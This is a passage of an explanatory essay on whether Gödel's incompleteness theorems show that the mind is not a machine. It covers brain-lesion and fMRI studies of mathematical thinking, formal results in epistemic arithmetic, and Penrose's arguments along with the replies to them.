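The patients also saw additions with two possible answers. In the exact version they picked the correct answer, and in the approximate version both answers were wrong and they picked the closer one. With larger numbers, BRI got 32.5% of the exact problems wrong and 5% of the approximate ones. LEC's error rate was normal, at 4.4% over both versions, but she took about 1.4 seconds longer to choose an approximate answer than an exact one, a far bigger gap than in healthy people. At first she refused to do the approximate version, saying she couldn't. When she agreed to try, she said she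 worked out the exact sum and compared it with the two options. Her times and her own account both suggest that she reached the same answers as healthy people by a different process.

Counting small groups of squares gave a similar result. Healthy people took 24 milliseconds longer for each extra square from one to three, so they seemed to see the number at a glance. BRI took 77 milliseconds longer, which was not significantly different from normal, while LEC took 540, as if she had to count even two or three. Both patients had other problems with memory or perception, and BRI was slow at nearly everything, so these two cases can't establish exactly what each system does. But the theory correctly predicted which difficulties would occur together, including those in the squares task, which involved no written numbers.

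### Mathematicians in a scanner

A person might need language for multiplication tables but not for thinking about topology. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing from the humanities and related fields. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Participants heard a statement, thought about it for four seconds, then judged it true, false or meaningless. Of the 90 statements, 72 came from analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, and 18 were about nature and history. One of the mathematical statements was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant."

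The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements right. The non-mathematicians did as well on general knowledge (64%) but got only 37% of the mathematics right, where guessing would give 33%. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in parietal, prefrontal and lower temporal areas on both sides of the brain. These areas overlapped with the ones that responded to simple calculation and to the sight of numerals, even when the researchers left out every statement that referred indirectly to numbers. Language areas were active while people listened to the sentences, but thinking about mathematics did not activate them more than thinking about general knowledge did. One very small overlap with language, in Brodmann area 44, disappeared in the more precise analysis of individual people.

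Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, since easy mathematics activated the network more than hard general knowledge did. But four seconds is only long enough to judge a statement, while mathematicians may spend months on a proof. Amalric and Dehaene also left open whether children need language to acquire mathematical concepts.

Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, followed children from preschool into elementary school and found that the network's main layout was in place before schooling, which then refined it. In adults, *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* again describes separate networks for mathematical and other sentences. Dehaene also co-wrote the study of children, so it is useful that researchers elsewhere have tested the separation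 of mathematics from language with different tasks.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, at least 17 of them on each reasoning task. In one task, people had to work out a rule from examples, such as the list 5, 7 turning into 7, 5, 7. Finding a rule engaged the language areas slightly more than applying a known one, but the difference was less than a quarter as large as that between reading sentences and reading lists of nonsense words. In another task, people judged simple arguments. Given that a block is blue if it is large, it is easy to infer that a large block is blue, and harder to infer that a block that isn't blue isn't large. The language areas responded to both inferences, since people had to read them, but no more strongly to the harder one.

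Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had lost much of their brains' language areas to strokes or other injuries. Both were at or near chance on tests of grammar and had trouble working out who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 list rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as good as healthy people of their age. Both scored well above average on a test of visual patterns. People with such severe language loss are rare, but two cases are enough to show that an adult can reason about rules without much grammar, though not that anyone could have learned to do so without language. Neither man had to produce a mathematical proof.

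A study with many more patients seems to point the other way. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, tested 104 people who had had strokes on the left side of the brain. They measured approximate number by having people choose the larger of two clouds of dots, and precise number with tests of calculation and of pointing to or writing numbers. People with worse language also did worse on the precise number tests, and the areas where damage impaired precise number overlapped considerably with language areas. Scores on the dot test were not significantly related to language.

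Kean and colleagues cite this study among others and reply that language areas lie close to areas for other abilities, so a stroke often damages both. A correlation between two losses therefore does not show that one ability depends on the other, but a person who loses one ability and keeps the other shows that the second does not depend on the first. The tests are also a reason for caution, because some of the four precise ones required people to understand spoken numbers, and three of the four came from the same set of tests that measured their language. Still, the results of Duricy and colleagues fit the case of BRI, who lost her multiplication tables along with much of her language. Smaczny, Karnath and Klein (2025) also link the retrieval of arithmetic facts to areas on the left side of the brain, including the angular gyrus, and the learning of such facts to a different network around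 the hippocampus.

This evidence suggests that adults use language for some parts of arithmetic, especially memorised facts and number words, and need it much less for reasoning about structure. Reasoning also involves more than one process. In Kean and colleagues' scans, finding rules engaged a network that responds to many kinds of demanding task, but the harder logical arguments engaged other areas.

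### What mathematicians report

Mathematicians had long said that they do not think in words. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard collected such reports for *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He wrote that words were absent from his mind when he really thought. While following Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, he pictured the known primes as a confused mass and the large number built from them as a distant point. Einstein told him that words "do not seem to play any part in my thought processes", a remark that Amalric and Dehaene quote. George Pólya, however, said that a decisive idea often came to him with a word or phrase.

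Henri Poincaré gave the most famous report in a lecture in 1908. He had been working on a new class of functions, but a trip had made him forget the work. As he stepped onto a bus, he realised that the transformations he had used were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once and checked the result later. Poincaré thought his unconscious mind had been trying out combinations of ideas and had passed on the ones that appealed to his sense of beauty.

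In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people are often wrong about why they do things. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people's descriptions of their thoughts can be good evidence if given during a task or immediately afterwards, but that their explanations of what caused those thoughts are much less reliable.

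The arithmetic studies support this distinction. LEC's account of her method fitted her slow responses, and Siegler's children described methods that fitted their times. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a scanning study in which 28 adults did mental arithmetic. The angular gyrus was most active on problems they said they had answered from memory, and a wider frontal and parietal network was active on those they said they had calculated. All these people were reporting steps they had just taken, but they could not have said how memory supplied an answer.

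By this standard, Hadamard's and Einstein's reports that they noticed no words are fairly credible, and the brain scans are consistent with them. But noticing no words doesn't show what kind of process was at work. Poincaré could report where he was when the idea came, though almost thirty years had passed. He could not observe his unconscious mind combining ideas, and the break might instead have helped him by letting him forget a bad approach. He also admitted that he sometimes felt certain of an idea and then found it was wrong when he tried to write down the proof. That matters for Gödelian arguments, which rely on what a mathematician can "see" to be true.

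### A microprocessor as a test case

Brain data seem to reflect the process of thinking more directly than answers or people's reports do, but it is hard to know whether neuroscientists interpret the data correctly, because there is no known account of how the brain works to check against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran early home computers and game consoles, and treated three video games as its behaviour.

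In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neurologist studies damage to different parts of a brain. Disabling some of them stopped only one of the games, such as *Donkey Kong*, from starting. Each of these transistors is part of a general circuit, perhaps one that adds binary digits, and that game happened to depend on it in a way the others did not. But a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the transistors were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors' activity and analysed it with several standard methods. They found patterns, but the patterns did not reveal how the chip processes information, and they doubted that more data alone would help.

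This does not refute any particular finding about mathematics, because a brain area isn't a transistor and evolution did not design brains the way engineers design chips, but it does limit what one can infer from those findings. BRI's and LEC's injuries show that multiplication and subtraction depend on partly different tissue, but they don't show what either piece of tissue computes. The overlap between calculation and topology in mathematicians' brains is also ambiguous, because a chip can use the same adding circuit to keep score and to move a character across the screen. Amalric and Dehaene's scans divided the brain into cubes 1.5 millimetres wide, each containing roughly a hundred thousand neurons, so quite different computations could look similar. Lemer and colleagues could say more about LEC's process because they also had her times and her own description.

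None of this evidence tests the mechanist thesis directly. The thesis concerns everything an idealised mathematician could ever prove, while a scan or a list of response times covers a few minutes of a real person's work. Knowing where the brain does mathematics also does not show whether a program could do the same mathematics. The evidence is more relevant to the separate claim that people do not reach their mathematical results by computing. In elementary arithmetic, that claim often looks false, because children count, carry and borrow by rules that researchers can write as programs, including the rules that give wrong answers. Nobody has a comparable account of how a mathematician finds a new axiom or method of proof, which is where Gödel and Turing thought any difference between minds and machines would lie.

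The subtraction studies weaken one of Lucas's replies. He said that people's contradictions are mistakes "rather than set policies", but a student who always borrows from the leftmost column has a set policy. The student finds that 365 − 109 is 166, but adding 109 back gives 275 instead of 365. They will contradict themselves in this way on every similar problem until somebody notices, yet they do not start believing that 0 = 1. Lucas could reply that the student will give up the rule once a teacher points out the contradiction. That is probably true of most students, but someone has to notice the contradiction first.

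## 1985 to 2014: Proofs about what a machine can know of its own program

Benacerraf's mathematician Anna ran into a contradiction just by applying two natural principles to what she can prove. Until someone found principles that avoid it, neither side could check whether Lucas's conclusion followed from his premises. The logician John Myhill had suggested a way around the contradiction in 1960, and in 1985 William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro published full systems of axioms based on it. The dispute then took a form that mathematicians could settle by writing down the assumptions about Anna as axioms, adding the mechanist thesis, and checking whether a contradiction follows.

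### An operator for "provable"

Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, presents the contradiction in a language that treats "Anna knows" as a property of code numbers, like "is even". Gödel's method can then produce a statement that is true exactly when Anna does not know it, which leads to the Knower paradox. Epistemic arithmetic instead adds to PA an operator K, which goes in front of a statement as "not" does, so that Kφ means "it is absolutely provable that φ". Because K applies to statements and never to their code numbers, Gödel's method cannot produce the paradoxical statement.

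The axioms of PA remain, and induction now also covers properties that involve K. There are four new principles, in which φ and ψ stand for any statements and → means "if … then":

- **K1:** Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of logic. Anna can prove every logical truth.
- **K2:** (K(φ → ψ) and Kφ) → Kψ. If she can prove an implication and its first part, she can prove its second part.
- **K3:** Kφ → φ. Whatever she can prove is true.
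- **K4:** Kφ → KKφ. If she can prove something, she can prove that she can prove it.

Anna can also prove all of these axioms. Because she can prove K3, she knows that she proves only truths. (For an idealised mathematician, "knows" and "can prove" are equivalent here.) She can therefore prove her own consistency in a few lines. By K3, if she could prove 0 = 1, then 0 would equal 1. It does not, so she cannot prove 0 = 1. This does not conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because the statement she has proved, "not K(0 = 1)", contains K and does not refer to any formal system. To turn it into the arithmetical statement Con(F), she would need to know how F is related to K.

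These assumptions are generous. Under K1, Anna knows every logical truth, and Koellner notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles. He accepts this for the sake of argument, because the more powers he grants Anna, the easier it should be to show that she surpasses every machine, and the more significant it is if nobody can.

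Gödel's disjunction refers to truths that Anna cannot prove, so expressing it requires a way to talk about truth. Koellner's system EAT adds a truth predicate T with the rules that Alfred Tarski gave in the 1930s. For example, "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true. T applies only to statements that do not contain T, which rules out "This sentence is false." The operator K does not apply to numbers, so one cannot write "there is a number x such that Kx", but T lets one say that there is a statement that yields a true statement when K is put in front of it.

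Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. This supports Gödel's description of it as a mathematically established fact, at least for anyone who accepts the axioms. But Schwarz suspects that the Knower paradox exposes a subtle inconsistency in the ordinary concept of mathematical knowledge, and that no serious philosophical argument can rest on such a concept. Expressing knowledge with an operator avoids the paradox, but only by limiting what one can say. If Schwarz is right, Lucas's argument is undermined at least as much as the replies to it.

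### Three mechanist theses

Let Fₑ be the set of statements that machine number e prints, and write K = Fₑ to mean that Anna can prove exactly those arithmetical statements that the machine prints. Reinhardt distinguished three claims, in which ∃e means "there is a machine e such that":

| Thesis | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Some machine matches Anna. |
| Strong | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Anna knows that some machine matches her. |
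| Super strong | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | There is a particular machine that Anna knows to match her. |

The weak thesis is the mechanist thesis. It is the negation of the first disjunct of Gödel's disjunction, which is the claim that no machine matches the mind. At one point Koellner mistakenly calls the weak thesis itself the first disjunct.

The super strong thesis contradicts the axioms. To see why, suppose that Anna knows machine e matches her, and let G be the Gödel sentence of that machine, so that PA proves that G is true exactly when the machine never prints G. Writing ↔ for "exactly when" and ¬ for "not", we can reason as follows:

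1. K(G ↔ the machine never prints G), because Anna can prove whatever PA proves.
2. K(KG ↔ the machine prints G), because she knows that the machine matches her.
3. K(G ↔ ¬KG), by combining steps 1 and 2.
4. K(KG → G), because she knows that she proves only truths.
5. K(¬KG). If she could prove G, then G would be true by step 4, and so by step 3 she could not prove it. Anna can follow this reasoning, so she can prove that she cannot prove G.
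6. KG, because by step 3 she knows that G follows from what she has just proved.
7. ¬KG, because by step 5 she can prove this, and whatever she can prove is true.

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other, so there is no machine that Anna knows matches her. From step 3 onwards, the argument derives the same contradiction as Benacerraf's appendix. The grammar of K doesn't allow a statement that refers to its own provability by Anna. But if she knows her own program, the arithmetical statement "the machine prints G" can replace "Anna can prove G", and the paradox returns.

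Now suppose that machine e matches Anna but she does not know it. Then G ↔ ¬KG still holds, but we can no longer assert K(G ↔ ¬KG). If Anna could prove G, it would be true, and so she could not prove it. She therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. She cannot prove its negation either, because that is false. No contradiction follows, and G is an absolutely undecidable truth. Gödel's disjunction implies that such truths exist if a machine matches the mind.

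### Models in which the mind is a machine

One failed derivation does not rule out others. To rule them all out, one has to prove that EAT remains consistent when the mechanist thesis is added as an axiom. Reinhardt (1985) proved this in *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory* by finding an interpretation of K that makes the thesis and all the axioms true together.

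His interpretation, which he credits to the logician M. H. Löb, uses a fixed formal system P that is stronger than PA and proves only truths. Kφ means "φ is true, and P proves φ". K1 and K2 then hold because P includes the rules of logic. K4 holds because checking a proof is a calculation, so if P proves φ, P can also prove that it does. K3 holds because it now means only that if φ is true and P proves φ, then φ is true.

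The words "φ is true, and" are needed, even though everything that P proves is true, because Anna has to know K3. On this reading, that means P has to prove it. Without those words, K3 would include "if P proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which P cannot prove because that amounts to proving its own consistency. The words make K3 a trivial truth of logic, which P can prove.

A machine can list everything that P proves, so in this model a machine matches Anna. She does not know that it does, because she does not know that P proves only truths. In Reinhardt's model, every arithmetical statement also keeps its usual truth value. PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent too, but it includes the false statement that PA proves a contradiction.

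The same model cannot show that the strong thesis is consistent. If Anna knew that some machine matched her, she could repeat the argument about G and conclude that there is some statement P does not prove. P would then have proved its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every statement. Reinhardt made this observation with Dick de Jongh. He had thought he could prove the strong thesis consistent, but Andrej Scedrov found a mistake in his draft, and Reinhardt published the claim as a conjecture.

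Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. Roughly, he divided Anna's knowledge into infinitely many levels ("stratification"). At each level she knows facts about the levels below, including that a machine could list what she knows there. He then showed that the levels are similar enough to merge into one ("collapsing"). The proof uses deep results about the ordinals, the numbers logicians use to count past infinity. Samuel Alexander later proved a weaker version by elementary methods in *Fast-collapsing theories*.

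Anna can therefore know that she is some machine, but there is no machine that she knows she is. The two claims differ only in the order of "K" and "∃e" and are easy to confuse. Someone who has bought every ticket in a raffle knows before the draw that one of their tickets will win, but there is no ticket that they know will win. Anna's position would be odder, because she would know that at least one machine matches her and that every such machine has a true Gödel sentence she cannot prove, but she could never identify one of these sentences. If she did, she would know that it was true and that she could not prove it.

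Koellner suggests that confusing these claims may have misled Lucas and Penrose. The incompleteness theorems show that there is no particular machine that Anna knows herself to be. It does not follow that she is not a machine, or even that she cannot know she is one.

Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, adds that knowing a matching machine exists would not give Anna a way to find it. Henry Rice proved that no program can pick out exactly the programs with a given output, unless every program has that output or none does. Anna might still write down her own program by accident, but she would then be unable to prove that it was hers.

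Since EAT is consistent with the mechanist thesis, no argument that uses only the axioms of EAT can refute the thesis. Such an argument cannot prove the thesis either. If we read Kφ as φ, so that Anna can prove every truth, all four principles hold trivially, and no machine matches her because no machine lists exactly the truths of arithmetic. This view of the mind is close to what Gödel believed.

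Lucas could reply that he relied on something more than EAT. Koellner claims only that the system "would seem to" cover the assumptions Lucas and Penrose made, because they never stated all of them. But anyone who still hopes to refute the thesis from Gödel's theorems now has to say what the additional assumption is. One candidate is a theory in which truth applies to statements about truth, which Penrose's later argument needs.

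### Knowing which systems are consistent

The most obvious additional assumption is that Anna can tell whether any given formal system is consistent. She could then find, for each consistent machine, a truth that it misses. Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, to show how strong this assumption is.

Georg Kreisel showed that one can state the Riemann hypothesis, R, as a claim that every whole number has a certain property, which a calculation can check for any particular number. Goldbach's conjecture also has this form. Let PA + R be Peano arithmetic (PA) with R as an extra axiom. If R is false, some number lacks the property. PA can confirm this by calculation, so it refutes R, and PA + R is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA + R is inconsistent, then PA refutes R, and R is false because PA proves only truths. So PA + R is consistent exactly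 if R is true.

When Koellner published this argument in 2018, the Riemann hypothesis was open, and the Clay Institute was offering a million dollars for a solution. Nobody could have determined whether PA + R was consistent without settling the hypothesis. The argument works equally well with any open statement of the same form.

Lucas and Penrose could answer that the idealised mathematician can settle such questions in principle, even if real mathematicians cannot yet. But the same reasoning applies to every statement of this form, so someone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could decide them all. These statements include every claim that a particular machine will run for ever, and Turing's work implies that no machine can decide all of those correctly. Crediting Anna with this ability therefore assumes from the start that she is not a machine.

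Anna can be right that one system is consistent and still go wrong if she keeps adding consistency statements, the method Lucas used in his contest with the mechanist. Cheng points out that F can be consistent when F + Con(F) is not. For example, PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent, but because its consistency implies that of PA, adding its consistency statement produces a system that proves both Con(PA) and the negation of Con(PA). To continue safely, Anna needs to know something stronger about F, such as that whenever F proves that a number with some checkable property exists, there is such a number. Knowing that the present system is consistent does not guarantee that the next one will be, which counts against Lucas's claim that the next step is always easy for a mind.

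### A machine that knows its own program

Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, begins with a question Gödel raised at a meeting in June 1972, whether there is anything paradoxical in the idea of a machine that completely knows its own program. The derivation above does not show that such knowledge is paradoxical by itself, because step 4 also assumes that Anna knows she proves only truths. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, drops that assumption and constructs a machine that knows exactly which machine it is, a result he first presented in his 2013 dissertation.

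For each number n, he starts with a list of axioms containing PA, K1, K2, K4 and the claim "what I know is exactly what program n prints". The list also states that the machine knows each of these axioms. For most n, the claim is false, because program n doesn't print exactly what follows from the axioms. But a routine procedure turns any n into a program that prints the consequences of the nth list. A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that for some n, this new program and program n print exactly the same things. For that n, the claim is true, and the machine knows its own program.

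All of this machine's axioms are true, so everything it knows is true, and K3 holds of it. But the machine does not know that K3 holds. It can reach step 3 and work out that G is true exactly when it does not know G, but without step 4 it cannot conclude that it does not know G.

Carlson's and Alexander's results together show that a machine that knows only truths can either know that it is truthful and that it has some program, or know exactly which program it has without knowing that it is truthful. Gödel had told Wang much the same thing. Aldini, Fano and Graziani have since defined a machine that knows both its exact program and its own truthfulness "in a specific case". Reinhardt's proof implies that such a machine cannot know both in full generality while satisfying all the other axioms.

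Alexander also describes series of machines. In one series, every machine knows the exact program of every other and knows that the machines below it in a certain order are truthful. Each machine can prove the Gödel sentence of any machine below it, just as people can prove the Gödel sentence of PA. So proving a truth that a given machine cannot prove does not require a different kind of mind.

The order matters because two consistent machines that know each other's programs cannot each prove that the other is truthful. If A could prove that B is truthful, and B could prove that A is consistent, then A could check B's proof and conclude that A itself is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, A would then be inconsistent. The same restriction would apply to two mathematicians if they were machines and had each other's programs.

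### From proof to evidence

Gödel had allowed that people might discover their own program empirically and become confident in it without a proof. Putnam (1985), in *Reflexive reflections*, extended the Gödelian reasoning about mathematical proof to inductive reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that their evidence supports but does not guarantee. He argued that if a program completely described how people ought to reason, they could not be justified in believing that it did, even on empirical evidence.

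The argument roughly follows the derivation about Anna, with "justified" in place of "provable". Suppose a program prints exactly the statements people are justified in accepting, and they are justified in believing that it does. Gödel's method gives a statement C that is true exactly when the program never prints C. Buechner (2020), in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, calls C the "Computational Liar". If the program printed C, people could watch it do so, and they would be justified both in accepting C and in rejecting it. If they are justified in trusting that good reasoning never leads to such a conflict, they may conclude that the program never prints C. But that conclusion is equivalent to C, so they are justified in accepting C, and the program prints it after all.

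This requires people to be justified in trusting that their own inductive reasoning is free of conflict, which is harder to accept than K3. By definition, an idealised mathematician's proofs contain no mistakes, but induction sometimes leads careful people to false conclusions, and they know it. Even if the argument works, people might still have a program, because the argument limits only what they can be justified in believing about it.

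Buechner thinks that evidence short of proof may offer a way out of the restriction, following a suggestion Kreisel made in 1972. The second incompleteness theorem prevents a system from proving its own consistency, but it does not prevent anyone from having good evidence that the system is consistent. Kreisel was sceptical of purely statistical evidence. People have little experience of establishing the soundness of formal systems that way, and he thought they trusted *Principia Mathematica* because they had reflected on what its terms mean. If people can support a system's consistency with either kind of evidence, a machine might be able to do so too, and the Gödelian argument would lose the difference between people and machines that it needs. Buechner allows that no program may be able to reflect on meaning, but Gödel's theorems do not show this, so it would need a separate argument.

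## 1989 to 2025: Penrose's two arguments and the replies

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge, in about 1952. Penrose (1996) recalls that until then he had been close to thinking of the mind as a computer, and that the theorem changed his view. In two popular books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that mathematical understanding is not a computation. The second book repeats the first book's argument and adds another, which most reviewers missed.

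### The argument of 1989

Penrose stated his original argument in terms of computations that never stop. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will run forever if the conjecture is true, so a proof of the conjecture would show that the program never stops. Suppose a program A captures every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Given two numbers q and n, A stops only if it has shown that program q never stops on input n.

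Some program, say program k, takes a single number n and runs A on the pair n, n. Running program k on input k is therefore the same computation as running A on the pair k, k. If this computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops, and A would be wrong. So if A is sound, the computation never stops, but A never establishes this.

A mathematician who knows that A is sound can follow this reasoning and conclude that the computation never stops, so A does not capture all of that mathematician's methods. Penrose inferred that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth". Gödel made the same claim in 1951, that a system people can prove sound does not contain everything they can prove. Nine people commented on *Shadows of the Mind* in the journal *Psyche*, and Penrose noted that none disputed this claim. But to conclude that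 mathematicians use no algorithm at all, he needed two more premises: that their methods are sound, and that they could come to know the soundness of any sound algorithm they used.

Penrose defended the premise about knowledge by picturing the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules. He argued that people can see that the axioms they use are true, and would hardly rely on rules that seemed dubious on inspection. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that a program simulating a whole brain would not look like this. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but one of the rules may be about as complicated as the brain. Hilary Putnam objected similarly, imagining a program that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book, and a rule for running it and writing down as a theorem any sentence it prints. Nobody could tell by reading the program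 whether the rule leads only to truths. Putnam's program falls between the two kinds Penrose had discussed, which were programs simple enough to grasp completely and programs too complex for anyone to write down.

Brain research might one day reveal which program a person runs. Chalmers pointed out that this would not help Penrose, because no contradiction arises when a system learns from outside evidence that it is consistent.

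In 1996 Penrose agreed that mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm whose soundness they could not perceive, but he thought this far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory leave open, and he argued that natural selection could not have favoured that ability because our ancestors never faced such questions. He suggested that it had instead favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a process that succeeds with unfamiliar problems could still be a program, since the 200 facts of column addition are enough to add numbers far longer than anyone has ever seen.

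Penrose also answered the complaint about length. People who built a robot mathematician might not understand its finished program, but they would know the procedures that produced it, such as the training of a neural network. A program too long to survey could therefore have a short description, and he argued that people could use that description to construct the formal system behind the robot's assertions. They could then specify the system, but doing so would not show whether everything the robot asserted was true.

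The logician Solomon Feferman rejected the argument although he shared Penrose's view of the mind. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995), he listed several technical mistakes in the book but did not think these alone undermined its case. He objected to the idea that people can trust a system only by understanding what its axioms are about. Logicians sometimes justify trust in a doubtful system by showing that it is consistent if a more trustworthy one is.

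Feferman's own reason for thinking that mathematical thought is not mechanical was how mathematicians find proofs. A machine can find theorems by generating every possible proof in turn, but mathematicians arrive at proofs through insight, experience and rules of thumb, and check them afterwards. That could be true even if some program printed exactly the theorems that people can prove, or if people themselves run a program that searches less crudely.

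### The argument of 1994

Penrose's new argument does not require anyone to examine a program and see that it is sound. He summarised it in a dialogue in which a robot mathematician follows the reasoning and goes mad. (He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the one in his story, but chatbots now do.)

Penrose wrote the argument in the first person, but it can be about Anna, the mathematician from Benacerraf's reconstruction. Let "Anna is F" mean that the formal system F proves exactly what Anna can prove, and let F′ be F with "Anna is F" as an extra axiom. Anna reasons as follows:

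1. Suppose that Anna is F.
2. Anna's methods of proof lead only to truths, so F is sound.
3. The only axiom that F′ adds is "Anna is F", which is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. Anna has now proved "if Anna is F, then G(F′)". By supposition F proves whatever she can prove, so F proves this.
6. F′ has "Anna is F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).

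Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so Anna is not F. The reasoning does not depend on which system F is, so it seems to show that she does not match any formal system.

Lucas needed the mechanist to tell him that the machine was consistent, and a machine given the same information could prove its own Gödel sentence. In this argument, Anna infers the soundness of F from her own soundness, and F′ already includes the information that she is F. Chalmers thought this argument avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's. In his version, Anna knows that she is F, so the argument would show only that people could never discover, even empirically, that they were some particular system. Penrose replied that Anna need only suppose that she is F, and concluded that people are not identical to any system they could know, whatever they come to believe about it.

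Still, Reinhardt had already proved that the mechanist thesis is consistent with the axioms of EAT, which include Anna's knowledge that she proves only truths. If Penrose's argument works, it must use something that EAT lacks.

### Mistakes

In *Penrose is Wrong*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995) rejected the premise that people's methods are sound. He cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which had a flaw that nobody found until 1890. He also denied that people who learned which program they run would have to believe it was sound. A program might respond to every statement P by printing "P and not P". An exact theory of the program's internal states would still be consistent, even though everything the program printed was a contradiction. If someone gave McDermott a listing of his own program, he would have no reason to expect all its conclusions to be right.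 He was answering an earlier passage of *Shadows of the Mind*, but the point also applies to step 2.

Penrose replied that mathematical errors are correctable, and that he was concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He had also argued that a computational account would fail even for a community that makes errors. McDermott reconstructed this argument with a thought experiment. A community of mathematicians has 500 years to answer whether a given computation stops, and another 500 to look for mistakes. Longer questions get more time. In the experiment, any answer that survives is right, and a program Q simulates the community.

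One can then write a program, the collector, that runs Q on every question of up to c symbols, collects the surviving answers and works out what follows from them. Given a program's number, the collector stops only if it derives that this program never stops when run on its own number. The collector's text is short because c appears in it only as a number, and even a very large number takes few digits to write. So if c is large enough, the questions the collector covers include whether the collector itself stops when run on its own number.

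The community can never settle that question. If "it never stops" survived as an answer, the collector would find it and stop, so the answer would be wrong. If "it stops" survived, it would be right, so the collector would have derived that it never stops. But the collector derives conclusions only from right answers, so that conclusion would also be true, which is a contradiction. The collector in fact never stops, but "it never stops" is not among the simulated community's surviving answers.

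McDermott called this argument "quite ingenious" and accepted its conclusion about reliable communities. It narrows Turing's 1947 reply, because a machine that makes mistakes but corrects them all within a predictable time is limited much as an infallible one is. But the argument does not show that people can do better. They would have to know that the simulated community is reliable to conclude that the collector never stops, and McDermott doubted that anyone could establish this.

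### Believing oneself consistent

Chalmers was willing to grant that people's underlying methods are sound, but not that people can know this with certainty. With help from Daryl McCullough, another commentator in *Psyche*, he showed that a contradiction follows if Anna is certain that she is consistent, even if she does not suppose that she is F.

Write B(P) for "Anna believes P", where she believes only what she regards as beyond doubt. Chalmers assumed that when Anna can prove something, she can prove that she believes it, and that she knows she draws simple logical conclusions and is aware of her own beliefs. Gödel's method provides a statement D that is true exactly when Anna does not believe D. She can then prove each of the following:

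1. D ↔ ¬B(D), by the construction of D.
2. B(D) → B(¬B(D)), because she believes step 1 and draws the consequence.
3. B(D) → B(B(D)), because she is aware of what she believes.
4. B(D) → B(0 = 1), because by steps 2 and 3 she would believe a contradiction, from which everything follows.
5. ¬B(0 = 1), because she is certain that she is consistent.
6. ¬B(D), from steps 4 and 5.
7. D, from steps 1 and 6.
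8. B(D), because she has just proved D.

Steps 6 and 8 contradict each other. Benacerraf's appendix had derived a similar contradiction from the principle that whatever Anna can prove is true, but here she needs only to be certain that she is consistent. The derivation does not mention a program, so the contradiction arises without supposing that Anna is F. Chalmers therefore thought that Penrose had blamed the wrong premise, and that Anna should instead give up the claim to know that she is sound.

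Penrose found this too drastic, because mathematicians do trust their methods of proof. He proposed instead to restrict what they assert to P-sentences, which are statements that some particular computation never stops. He imagined a being that announces every true P-sentence and nothing else, which no program could do. The being can reflect privately that all its announcements are true, and no contradiction follows, because D is not a P-sentence and so the being never has to announce it. Penrose thought that if "sound" in his argument means only "right about P-sentences", Chalmers's objection fails.

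He was right that Anna can consistently trust herself within limits, as she does in epistemic arithmetic. But his argument requires her to trust herself beyond such limits. Although G(F′) is a P-sentence, "if Anna is F, then G(F′)" is not, because it is partly about what Anna can prove. Stern (2018), in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, points out that if the principles about provability cover only arithmetical statements, the argument fails at step 3, which infers that F′ is sound, and at step 5, which infers that Anna can prove "if Anna is F, then G(F′)".

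In 2025, Schwarz offered another reason to think that the difficulty is not special to machines. He argued that if a person is aware of their mathematical beliefs, and no contradiction follows from those beliefs in PA, then the beliefs cannot be used in PA to prove that none follows. He only sketched the proof for minds that no machine matches, but if it is right, such minds face the same restriction as machines.

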